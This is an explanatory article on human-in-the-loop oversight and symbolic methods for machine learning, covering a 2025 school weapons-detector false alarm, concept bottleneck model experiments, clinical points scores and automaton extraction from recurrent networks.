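# Human-in-the-loop decision making and symbolic frameworks for machine learning models: nine cases

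## What it means to keep a person in the loop, and what symbols add

Human-in-the-loop decision making is the practice of giving a person a defined role in a decision that a machine recommends or makes. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and armies rely on it where a mistake could injure someone or treat them unjustly. The machine usually uses a learned model, a program whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it by hand. Such a model can sort thousands of images or loan applications in a day, but it is hard to tell from the numbers inside it why it sorted them as it did.

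A second safeguard is a symbolic framework, a vocabulary of explicit concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "kidney donor", with rules or logic for combining them. Engineers use one to state what a learned model must do, explain what it did, or relate its output to other facts. A neurosymbolic system is a program that combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The two safeguards work together wherever a person has to understand a machine's output well enough to accept, correct or refuse it.

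### One alarm and the people around it

On 20 October 2025 Omnilert, a system that scans camera footage for firearms, flagged a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly armed. He was waiting outside with friends after football practice and had a bag of crisps. The system issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. These times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Police drew their guns, detained four teenagers and found no weapon.

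People could act at five points. District officials had written the rules beforehand. Under those rules, the safety office either validates an alert, which then goes to the police, or cancels it, and no action follows. The office's reviewers could approve or refuse the machine's choice. Others had the role of watching. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer asks why none of those ten got word to the officers on their way. The rules also made the principal a watcher, but she decided the case for herself from the video. Afterwards, the state's Inspector General for Education reviewed the incident and recommended more training and a review of how many people receive alerts.

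The usual names for these arrangements depend on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the decision takes no effect until a person makes or approves it. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it. By this test the district had a human in the loop. Its superintendent said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that humans "have to verify" a threat before police respond. That was true of the alert's path through the software, but the officers came because of a telephone call to the precinct, which needed nobody's approval.

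A person who checks a machine can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists as a myth the belief that automation does not affect human judgment. Kenwood is a poor example of this bias. The three reviewers overruled the alert within two minutes, although it had a confidence rating of 90 per cent according to the students' complaint, on which no court has ruled, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. It is less clear whether the principal showed automation bias. The complaint alleges that she overrode the cancellation. She told the Inspector General that she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds, and his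 report suggests that anyone zooming in on the image on a phone could miss the text message. On her account, the fault was in how the system delivered the cancellation.

### The "humanwashing" objection

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They argue that people use it to imply safety and seldom explain what the human does, a practice they call humanwashing, after greenwashing. Part of the confusion comes from the history of the word "loop". In the remote-controlled machines of early control engineering, sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the motors, and an operator joined that circuit. A decision about a loan or an alarm has no such return path. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" receives information and normally need not act. The Kenwood district kept its principal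 in the loop in this everyday sense, but she acted as though she were part of a control circuit.

Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" in a third sense, to describe people correcting a model during training. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a loop but point out that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

They also see a legal incentive to keep the phrase vague. On their reading, the right to an explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal reviewer can exempt a decision. They also draw on Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argued in 2022 that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then shirk responsibility for the harm.

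A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 experiments from more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combining the two lowered performance when the AI alone was better than the human, and raised it when the human alone was better. This comparison is demanding, because a team can fall short of its best member and still beat the person who would otherwise have decided alone. An average score also leaves out other reasons to want a human involved, such as having someone who answers for the result. Studies of credit and welfare decisions show that how often reviewers catch a machine's errors varies a good deal with the setting.

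*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and contains no new data. It establishes that readers learn almost nothing from the phrase "human in the loop" alone. It doesn't show that review is useless, and at Kenwood the designated reviewers got the answer right. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes a similar view in its checklist, EDPS (2026), which says that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation carries it out.

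### A rule in words and in logic

The district's rule is short enough to write in symbols. Let V stand for "the safety office validates the alert", C for "the safety office cancels the alert" and S for "someone sends the police on this alert". Then:

V → S

C → ¬S

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". This is propositional logic, which joins statements that are either true or false using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". An if-then formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. At Kenwood, V was false, while C and S were true. The first formula holds because nobody validated anything, and the second fails.

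Propositional logic has no clock, though. Suppose the police had set out at 7:05 and the office had cancelled at 7:06. C and S would both be true and the second formula would come out false, although nobody had broken the rule. Linear temporal logic repairs this by reading formulas over a sequence of moments. It adds G, "always" (at this moment and every later one), and F, "eventually" (at this moment or some later one):

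G(C → G ¬S)

G(V → F S)

The first line now means that once the office cancels an alert, nobody sends the police on it. A patrol that left at 7:05 doesn't break this rule, but a dispatch at 7:21, the time in the complaint, does. After the students sued, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is this formula in English.

Writing the rule out also shows what is wrong with it. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a dispatch a week later would satisfy the second line, and a usable version needs a limit in seconds. The first line is too strict because it forbids sending the police even if the safety office looks again and changes its mind. After the incident, the district told administrators to take any concerns directly to its safety director, which amounts to an exception allowing dispatch only if the office reopens the alert. Each letter also covers a single alert, while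 the district has had thousands. First-order logic adds variables and quantifiers, so one formula can cover every alert x that the office cancels.

Engineers use formulas like these in three ways. One is to specify what a model must do. Many networks output degrees rather than plain true or false, so a common method gives each statement a value from 0 to 1 and computes "a → b" as, for example, min(1, 1 − a + b). If a network rates "gun" at 0.9 and "raise alert" at 0.4, the rule "gun → raise alert" scores 0.5, and training adds a penalty to push the score up. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, note that such penalties do not ensure that the finished model obeys the rule, and they recommend hard constraints where it must.

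Another use of symbols is to interpret an existing model. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* describes a method for querying a trained network in logic. One query tests whether two people in the same risk category always receive the same outcome when only one of them belongs to a protected group. The result measures how fully the network satisfies the query, and a user who dislikes it can turn the query into a constraint for the next round of training.

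Symbols can also put a model's output in context without changing the model. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a tool for cancer-trial screening in which language models pull facts such as tumour stage and past treatment out of patients' records. The tool then files the facts under the trial's written inclusion and exclusion criteria, and a coordinator resolves the ambiguities and decides. Kenwood's principal had no such help and received the picture in one message and the word "cancelled" in another. The Inspector General advised that staff rely on the Omnilert app, where everyone sees the alert in the same format. This is a modest step towards giving staff that context.

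### Tying symbols to the world

A formula is only as good as the connection between its symbols and the facts. Grounding makes that connection by tying a symbol, such as "gun", to the data a system receives. C is easy to ground because it corresponds to a button that a reviewer presses, but S is harder. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, no further action took place in the Omnilert system after the cancellation. A program checking the rule inside that software would therefore have found C and no S, and passed the case as compliant while police cars were on the road.

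"Gun" is harder still, because a network receives only numbers for the brightness and colour of pixels. The Inspector General concluded that the alert was triggered by the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near the hip and held something that stuck out slightly past the fingers. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag. On either account, the system had linked the symbol "gun" to a visual pattern that other things can share.

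Adding more rules does not necessarily fix this. The network can reduce the penalty in the example above by raising its rating for "raise alert" or by lowering its rating for "gun". Researchers call the general problem a reasoning shortcut, in which the network learns concepts that satisfy the rules but do not mean what people mean by them. For example, if a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network that labels every pedestrian "red light" will still stop every time it should, so testing that rule will not reveal the error. The error appears later, when another rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

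The level of description also involves a trade-off. Describing objects and shapes makes an explanation readable but harder to make precise than describing individual pixels, which can be exact and useless. Scaraggi and colleagues report that the field has no agreed method for turning symbols into something a network can compute with.

### Symbols as a shared language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that an AI system should have a symbolic interface whether or not it reasons in symbols. They consider it an open question whether AI systems need symbols for their own reasoning, but say people need them to deal with these systems, because people explain themselves and give advice in symbols. Building the interface involves drawing up a first vocabulary for the task, grounding it in the model's representations, and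 then extending it as users find gaps.

That leaves open what kind of symbols to use. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* argues that ordinary English, which language models accept, is not a good enough interface, because it is ambiguous and only a formal logic lets people evaluate the answers objectively. Users must then write and read logic, with or without software to help them, and experimenters have to test whether people can read formal rules. Ambiguity was not the problem at Kenwood, where "cancelled" meant the same thing to everyone who read it.

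Scaraggi and colleagues have built the idea into NeSy-HAIC, a general design for neurosymbolic human-AI collaboration. When a case arrives, a module called the ante hoc delegator decides whether a human expert or the model should handle it, for instance by checking whether the input looks unlike the training data. If the model handles the case, a second module, the post hoc delegator, checks the output and passes the case to an expert if the output looks unreliable, a step called deferral. The two modules, the model and the experts all use the same store of rules and facts. Experts can amend this store, and another component extends it automatically from experience. In their driving example, one rule gives the car control when the driver's fatigue passes a limit.

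Their labels differ from the common ones. They call an expert "in the loop" if the expert does the task in place of the model, and "on the loop" if the expert reviews outputs that the second module flags. If the test is what happens when the person does nothing, that reviewer may well count as in the loop.

NeSy-HAIC is a conceptual design. Its inventors illustrate it with driving and the ranking of computer-security alerts, but report no experiments. They concede that rules are expensive to collect, that mixing logic with neural networks slows a system down, and that there is no standard way to validate the combination. The Kenwood case suggests a further problem with the second module, which they say is typically triggered by a low confidence score. If the complaint has the figure right, the Kenwood alert scored 90 per cent, so a trigger set at, say, 80 would have let it through without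 review. The district's cruder rule, that a person looks at every alert, caught the mistake.

### Four questions to ask of any design

One question is what the person sees. The Kenwood principal saw an enlarged picture on a phone. Wilson and colleagues would also ask when the person sees it, since a reviewer who gives an opinion before the machine does is in a different position from one who responds to the machine's opinion.

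What can the person change? The safety office could cancel an alert in the software and had no means of recalling a telephone call.

Omnilert's engineers and the district each wrote some of the symbols. The engineers decided what counts as looking like a firearm, and the district decided what follows from a validated alert. A fault in either will look much the same to the person it affects.

The Inspector General found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's alerts required a call to the police. That figure gives some idea of the reviewers' workload, but not of how many guns the cameras missed or whether the reviewers ever cancelled a real alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports little to no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting in a real school. Omnilert was running at Antioch High School in Nashville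 in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another student. No camera running the detector had the gun in view, so the reviewers had no alert to check.

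## Sparrows and phishing emails: correcting a model's named concepts

The safety office at Kenwood could cancel an alert, but it had no way to tell the detector which part of the picture it had misread. A concept bottleneck model allows that kind of correction. The network first predicts named concepts, such as "striped chest", and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. A person can change a wrong concept, and the model recomputes the answer. Researchers call such a change an intervention. Experiments with sparrows, emails, skin images and blackjack have given mixed results on whether interventions help.

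### From a photograph to an answer

Take a model that tells apart two North American birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The input x is a photograph. The concept predictor, g, turns it into a short list of numbers, one for each concept. A second and usually much simpler predictor, f, turns that list into a species. In symbols:

y = f(g(x))

Here g(x) is the list of concept values and y is the answer. The photograph can affect the answer only through the list, so the list is a bottleneck.

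The six concepts below come from a real experiment, but the weights and values are invented for illustration. Each value runs from −1 (clearly absent) to +1 (clearly present). The predictor f multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. A total above zero means Savannah sparrow, and a total below zero means Le Conte's. The bird in the photograph is a Savannah sparrow, and g has missed its stripes.

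| Concept | Weight | Value from g | Weight × value | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Plain sides | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Crested head | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| White throat | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Striped chest | +2.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | +2.0 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | +3.3 |

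The first total is negative, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". When a person who sees the stripes clicks on "striped chest", the program replaces −0.9 with +1 and the prediction changes to "Savannah". Under the usual formula for turning a total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), the probability of a Savannah sparrow rises from 0.38 to 0.96. Correcting "crested head" instead would have raised the total only to −0.2 and left the prediction wrong. The click does not change the model, so if g misses the stripes in the next photograph, somebody has to click again.

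Engineers can train the two parts independently. In that case g learns to match concept labels that people have attached to the photographs, and f learns to predict the species from those same true labels. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's output, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a single sum:

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

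λ sets how much weight the concepts get. With λ close to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concepts" may mean nothing, and with a very large λ it behaves like a sequentially trained one. In independent training, f is trained only on true concept values, which are also what a person supplies when correcting the model. Independently trained models therefore tend to gain the most from corrections and do slightly worse without them.

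### Knee X-rays and a person who is never wrong

In 2009 researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals from named attributes, but networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with deep networks and focused on intervention, in which a person corrects the concepts the model predicts. One model graded osteoarthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale after predicting ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its typical error was 0.418 of a grade under sequential or joint training, against 0.441 for a standard network. The other task was to identify a bird's species from 200 candidates using 112 attributes. The best bottleneck model got 19.9% of photographs wrong, against 17.5% for the standard network.

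They then replaced some predicted concepts with the true values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part. The corrections came from the dataset, which stood in for a person who never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic and said that more careful human studies would be needed to show that a radiologist and a model together do better than either alone. In the bird dataset, every bird of a species had the same attributes, set by majority vote, so a "true" value gave the model information about the species as well as the photograph.

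### What 705 people did with the concepts

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments with native English speakers from the UK. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told the two sparrows apart. The researchers chose emails because most people know them but can disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone", one of the six email concepts. They chose sparrows because few people know them but anyone can look for stripes. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels and 74% of the email labels.

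One group of participants had no support, a second saw only the model's label, a third saw the label and the six concepts as blue or grey boxes, and a fourth could also click those boxes to change them, which updated the label. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The model labelled eight of the ten correctly.

| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
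| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support beat no support, and the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement came with the label alone. With sparrows, both concept groups did reliably better than unaided people, and the label-only group did not. The gap between the concept groups and the label-only group was also small enough to be chance, which weakens the evidence for concepts.

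A reviewer's main job is to catch the model's mistakes. On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time and people who saw fixed concepts 68%, a barely statistically significant difference. The group with editable concepts did not differ reliably from either. On the sparrows that the model misclassified, the published averages imply that unaided people were right roughly 70% of the time, people with the label alone or with fixed concepts only about half the time, and people with editable concepts 60%. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and each person saw only two such birds, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. The benefit on sparrows came from the eight birds that the model classified correctly, on which unaided people scored 74%, the label-only group 85%, and the two concept groups 90% and 89%. Seeing the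 concepts seems to have made people more likely to follow the model when it was right, which is useful but different from helping them catch its mistakes.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). People changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correctly detected ones, but they left most of the errors in place. In the sparrow task they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones, and in the email task 22% and 9%.

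Editing was associated with higher accuracy only in the sparrow experiment. Participants were 88% accurate on sparrows where they changed something and 79% on the others, compared with 82% and 83% for emails. Excluding people who never edited raises the editable group's sparrow score to 86%, just reliably above the label-only group's. It also raises the group's score on sparrows the model got wrong from 60% to 65%. Bogani and colleagues concede that people who edit may be more motivated, but doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion in the email experiment brought no comparable improvement.

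That reply is not very strong, because clicking to correct concepts could improve the email model much less than the sparrow model. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the sparrow model got all 59 test photographs right, compared with 81.4% when it used its own concept values. The email model improved only from 92.3% to 93%. The researchers attribute the difference between the two tasks to fuzzy concepts and familiar material, but the email model's lack of room for improvement may explain as much of it.

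The researchers excluded 209 of the sparrow experiment's 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained were probably the more attentive ones, so the experiment may understate the benefit of support.

Overall trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups that saw the model's output. Participants who edited concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group on only one question, whether the system could do the task better than a human novice. Their median was 3.5 out of 7 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. Since the model was wrong on one item in five, the lower rating may be better informed. In the sparrow task, people with editable concepts were more confident in their answers than unaided people.

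An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data suggests a drawback to showing people concepts they cannot change. These people tended to reject a correct label more often as the number of visible concept errors rose. People who could fix the errors showed no such tendency. The effect was small.

### Dermatologists and card players

Earlier studies had suggested that the gains would be modest. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) asked twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Each image showed either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The model was right on 70% of the images, and participants could adjust its concepts with sliders. The seven who did were right on 78.6% of the images, and the other five on 78.0%. All twelve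 had the model's help, so the experiment cannot show whether they did better with it than they would have done alone.

The doctors agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time on images where they adjusted a concept, and 82% of the time on the rest. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that intervening brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's real accuracy, and that they trusted it too much when they did not intervene. The doctors may also have used the sliders on images where they already doubted the answer.

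The doctors' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed a diagnosis. Correcting a clinically important feature has little effect if the model gives that feature little weight, as with "crested head" in the sparrow example.

The lay study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that advised them on the best move. Half had a model that was 98.9% accurate, and half had one that the researchers had handicapped by training it on a different design of aces and sevens. Showing the model's concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the handicapped one. Letting people change the concepts brought no reliable further improvement. With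 the handicapped model, people who made changes chose correctly 84.3% of the time, against 75.7% for those who could have made changes but didn't. With the good model, people who made changes did slightly worse. Groups of thirteen are too small to settle this, and Bogani and colleagues also object that the sliders let people set a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten, to a value in between.

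Both sets of experiments suggest that seeing a model's concepts is of some use to people who are unsure of the task, and that changing them helps mainly when the model's concept errors lead to wrong answers.

### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept value is usually a number, so it can carry more information than yes or no. Suppose, as another invented case, that joint training has led g to give every Savannah sparrow a "white throat" value of 0.62 and every Le Conte's sparrow 0.58. The screen shows a white throat for both, but f can tell the species apart perfectly from that small difference, whatever the throats look like. Researchers call this concept leakage, meaning that the concept values carry information about the answer that their names do not describe. A user cannot see this information and erases it by setting the value to 1.

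In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a hummingbird photograph that showed certain concepts. The values for several of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, and two of the four they display came out wrong, but the model still named the right species. This result is consistent with leakage, though a single photograph is weak evidence for it.

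Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Measuring What Matters*. They generated pictures of cartoon robots of two made-up types, Glorps and Drents, so they knew which body parts decide the type. They then rounded each of the model's concept values to 0 or 1, so that 0.8 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. Rounding left the model's yes-or-no prediction for each concept unchanged, so a model that used only those predictions would have given the same answers. When software had supplied the concepts or their labels, accuracy fell sharply, and by about as much as when the researchers put in the true values. One standard bottleneck model was right on 71.9% of robots before any correction and on 53.6% after every concept was set to its true value, so a reviewer who corrected every concept perfectly would have reduced it almost to guessing.

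Independent training is a partial defence because f never receives g's output during training. The Trento researchers trained their models this way. Koh and colleagues had encountered the problem in 2020, when a joint model with a very low λ got slightly worse after they supplied true concept values.

### Simulated reviewers and real ones

Leakage can make corrections harmful, while simulations with perfect answers overstate how much corrections help. Skirzyński and colleagues found that their standard bottleneck model, given the right list of concepts, classified 84.5% of robots correctly without help, compared with about 88% for an ordinary network. One perfect correction per robot raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 91.8%. When they simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, one correction per robot gave 88.6%, about level with the ordinary network. Letting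 this expert correct every uncertain concept gave only 86.0%, because the expert's mistakes accumulated.

They also let a language model make the corrections. It was also right about 80% of the time, but its corrections made the bottleneck model slightly worse. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the question the bottleneck model needed the most help with. So a reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the reviewer will be.

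A reviewer also cannot correct a concept that is missing from the list. In one test, the researchers drew up the list from a sample that contained only six of the ten foot shapes. Robots with the other four shapes made up 40% of the test set. Even with every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model stayed about two points behind the ordinary network.

Rules that people write into the model can also make corrections less useful. Some practitioners restrict a concept's weight to match expert opinion, for instance by preventing a symptom from counting as evidence of health. The researchers applied a plausible but mistaken restriction that made the model ignore knees. Accuracy before any correction went up, which would have looked like success, but correcting every concept then added only one or two points, down from about eight.

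All these simulations assume that somebody makes the correction. In the email and sparrow experiments, people left most of the wrong concepts alone.

### Newer designs, and models that ask

One response is to let each concept hold more information. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, and a probabilistic version uses a range of likely values. In the robot tests without corrections, these designs sometimes did better than the standard model, because they could use information from the image that the named concepts didn't capture. None made up for the missing foot shapes, and none beat the ordinary network on that incomplete list. Where software had supplied the concepts, the embedding model was the most stable, staying near 85% whatever the corrections were. The drawback is that a person's corrections made almost no difference to its answers.

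Huang and colleagues keep the standard design and change the training. They add a penalty that pushes the network to group its internal features by concept and keep the groups apart. This raised accuracy on bird photographs from 65.3% to 68.7%, with no real change in concept accuracy. They trained each model only once for this comparison, so part of the gain could be luck.

A model can also ask people for help, so that correction doesn't depend on them noticing its errors. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with Sudoku boards, where a valid board has to satisfy 27 rules, such as "row 5 contains every digit once", and each rule is a concept. Each model could decline to answer when it was unsure. With a required accuracy of 99%, an ordinary network answered for 2.6% of the boards and the bottleneck model for 79.8%. The bottleneck model's share rose to 84.0% when simulated reviewers checked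 up to three of the 27 rules on each remaining board. Sudoku is an easy case, though, because the list of rules is complete and each has a definite answer.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns during training when to defer to a person. Each predictor has one extra possible output that means "defer", so the model can hand over a single concept, the final answer or both. Training aims to minimize a total penalty. Each prediction the model makes itself adds 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each prediction it defers adds a fixed amount, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

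Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is wrong about stripes in 30% of photographs like the one above and the person in 10%. With a fee of 0.1, deferring to the person gives an average loss of 0.2 and answering gives 0.3, so the model should defer. With a fee of 0.25, deferring gives 0.35, so the model should answer. No practical method minimises this loss directly, so Pugnana and colleagues train on a substitute and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original loss. Because f works from named concepts, a user can also see which of them led the model to defer on the final answer.

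The reported accuracy is high, but the model has to ask the person more questions. Its behavior depends heavily on the penalty set for consulting the person. On an artificial dataset, a penalty below 0.05 made the model leave every final answer to the person. The tests used simulated people and previously recorded answers, so they don't show how someone would respond to a stream of questions about a bird's throat and stripes. Training also requires the person's own answers, including mistakes, alongside the correct ones, so that the model can learn which concepts that person tends to get wrong.

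## Seizure risk and text recognition: models turned into rules

A person can read the concepts and weights of a concept bottleneck model, but not the neural network that produces the concept values. One way to go further is to fit a model so short that a person can calculate its output on paper, like the points scores doctors use. Another is to train an ordinary network and then look for rules that reproduce its behaviour, as researchers have done with networks that recognise email addresses and with parts of language models.

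### A points score for seizures

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so staff cannot see them, but they show up on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A review, *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, cites a meta-analysis in which continuous EEG found non-convulsive seizures, single or prolonged, in 15.6% of more than 20,000 critically ill adults whose doctors were concerned about seizures. Recording for days is laborious and costly. According to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, monitoring one patient for a long time can also prevent another from being monitored where equipment is scarce.

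Researchers developed the 2HELPS2B score to estimate the risk of seizures in hospital patients. According to *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, estimates of risk from a first EEG may help doctors decide how long to keep recording. A score of this type gives each finding a few points, and the doctor adds them up. Here is an invented example, which shows the arithmetic and is not 2HELPS2B itself:

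| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Past seizures | +2 | +2 |
| Brain infection | +1 | +1 |
| Recent cardiac arrest | +1 | 0 |
| Normal first EEG | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 |

Suppose the risk is 1/(1 + e^(4 − total)). A total of 3 gives a risk of 27%. If a relative then explains that the "past seizure" was a faint, the doctor can remove its 2 points and see the total fall to 1 and the risk to 5%.

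Ordinary statistical fitting would produce weights such as 1.83 and 0.94, which nobody wants to add up at a bedside, and rounding them afterwards can spoil the predictions. An optimiser can avoid this by searching directly among whole numbers, say from −5 to 5, for the set of points with the lowest value of

average prediction error + λ × number of findings used

A common measure of the error for one patient is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of what actually happened. For the patient above, the error is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, if a seizure occurs and −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if not. The number λ sets how much an extra finding must improve the predictions to be included, so a larger λ gives a shorter score. With 20 candidate findings and eleven possible values for each, there are more than 10^20 combinations, too many to try one by one. The program instead rules out whole groups at once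 by proving that no combination in the group can beat the best score found so far.

*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 2HELPS2B on 670 routine EEGs that one unit recorded between October 2018 and March 2023. The score's most common risk factor in these patients was a history of seizures, which a doctor can find in the notes without interpreting a recording. Doctors ordered more than three-quarters of the EEGs because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness, so the results may not apply to patients who weren't suspected of having seizures.

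Predicting seizures accurately also doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. The review of EEG monitoring describes a Swiss trial of 364 patients that compared 30 to 48 hours of continuous recording with two 20-minute recordings. Continuous recording detected more seizure activity, but mortality after six months was similar. This suggests that a score that shortens monitoring for low-risk patients is more likely to free up equipment and staff time than to reduce deaths.

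### Rudin's argument for readable models

A points score needs no separate explanation, because the points that add up to the answer also explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this. She objects to using a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated to follow, and adding an explanation afterwards. She thinks this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm in fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

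Much of the disagreement is about fidelity, which is how often an explanation or extracted rule agrees with the model it describes. If a rule agrees with a network on 97 cases in 100, it misdescribes the network on the other three, and the reader cannot tell which three. If the rule agreed on every case, the hospital or court could use it instead of the network.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds a historical reason. Researchers developed the field essentially for low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. As an example of a worse fit, the paper cites the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. People using it to decide whether to go outdoors could not check the calculation. The paper questions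 whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box and criticizes most users of machine learning for never trying to build a readable alternative. If that criticism is right, many claims about how much accuracy a readable model would sacrifice are guesses.

The case for readable models is easier to accept for hospital records than for photographs or prose, where a rule about single pixels or letters would mean little to a reader. Rudin nonetheless includes computer vision among the areas where readable models could replace black boxes. Concept bottlenecks are an attempt to build such models for images, though they were slightly less accurate than the standard network in Koh and colleagues' bird test.

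Short rules also need someone to supply their inputs. A seizure score can be short because a trained reader has already reduced the EEG recording to a few findings, and not every hospital has such readers. A network that worked from the raw recording would not need the reader, but it would be a black box again.

Engineers can also use extracted rules to find faults in a network before anyone relies on it. Rudin's objection does not really apply to this use, because a rule can be wrong in many places and still help find faults.

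### A network redrawn as a diagram

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) set out to redraw recurrent networks, which were then central to language processing, as deterministic finite automata. A recurrent network reads a string one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, its internal state, after each character. The networks in the paper accepted or rejected each string. A deterministic finite automaton is a diagram of circles joined by arrows. A person begins at the start circle, follows the arrow for each character, and accepts the string if the last circle is marked as accepting.

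The method builds on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* constructs the diagram from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which software answers by running the network. The second is whether a proposed diagram agrees with the network on every string. If it doesn't, the algorithm needs a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

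One of their test languages contains all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. L* would learn it roughly as follows. The network accepts the empty string, "0" and "1", so the algorithm proposes a diagram with a single circle that accepts everything. It then receives the counterexample "000" and adds "00" to the end of short strings it has already tried. The network accepts "100" and rejects "000", so strings ending in 1 and strings ending in 0 need different circles. Similar tests separate one 0 from two, and two from three. The finished diagram has four circles, three for having just read no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and a dead end after the third 0 in a row.

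The question about every string is hard to answer because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible internal states into regions, starting with one region that covers everything, and treat each region as a circle in a second, cruder diagram. They then compare the two diagrams, and where these disagree about a string, the software runs the network on it. If the L* diagram was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the cruder diagram was wrong, the software splits one of its regions in two. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the L* diagram and the network classify differently. Agreement between the two diagrams doesn't prove that they match the network, because both could be wrong in the same way.

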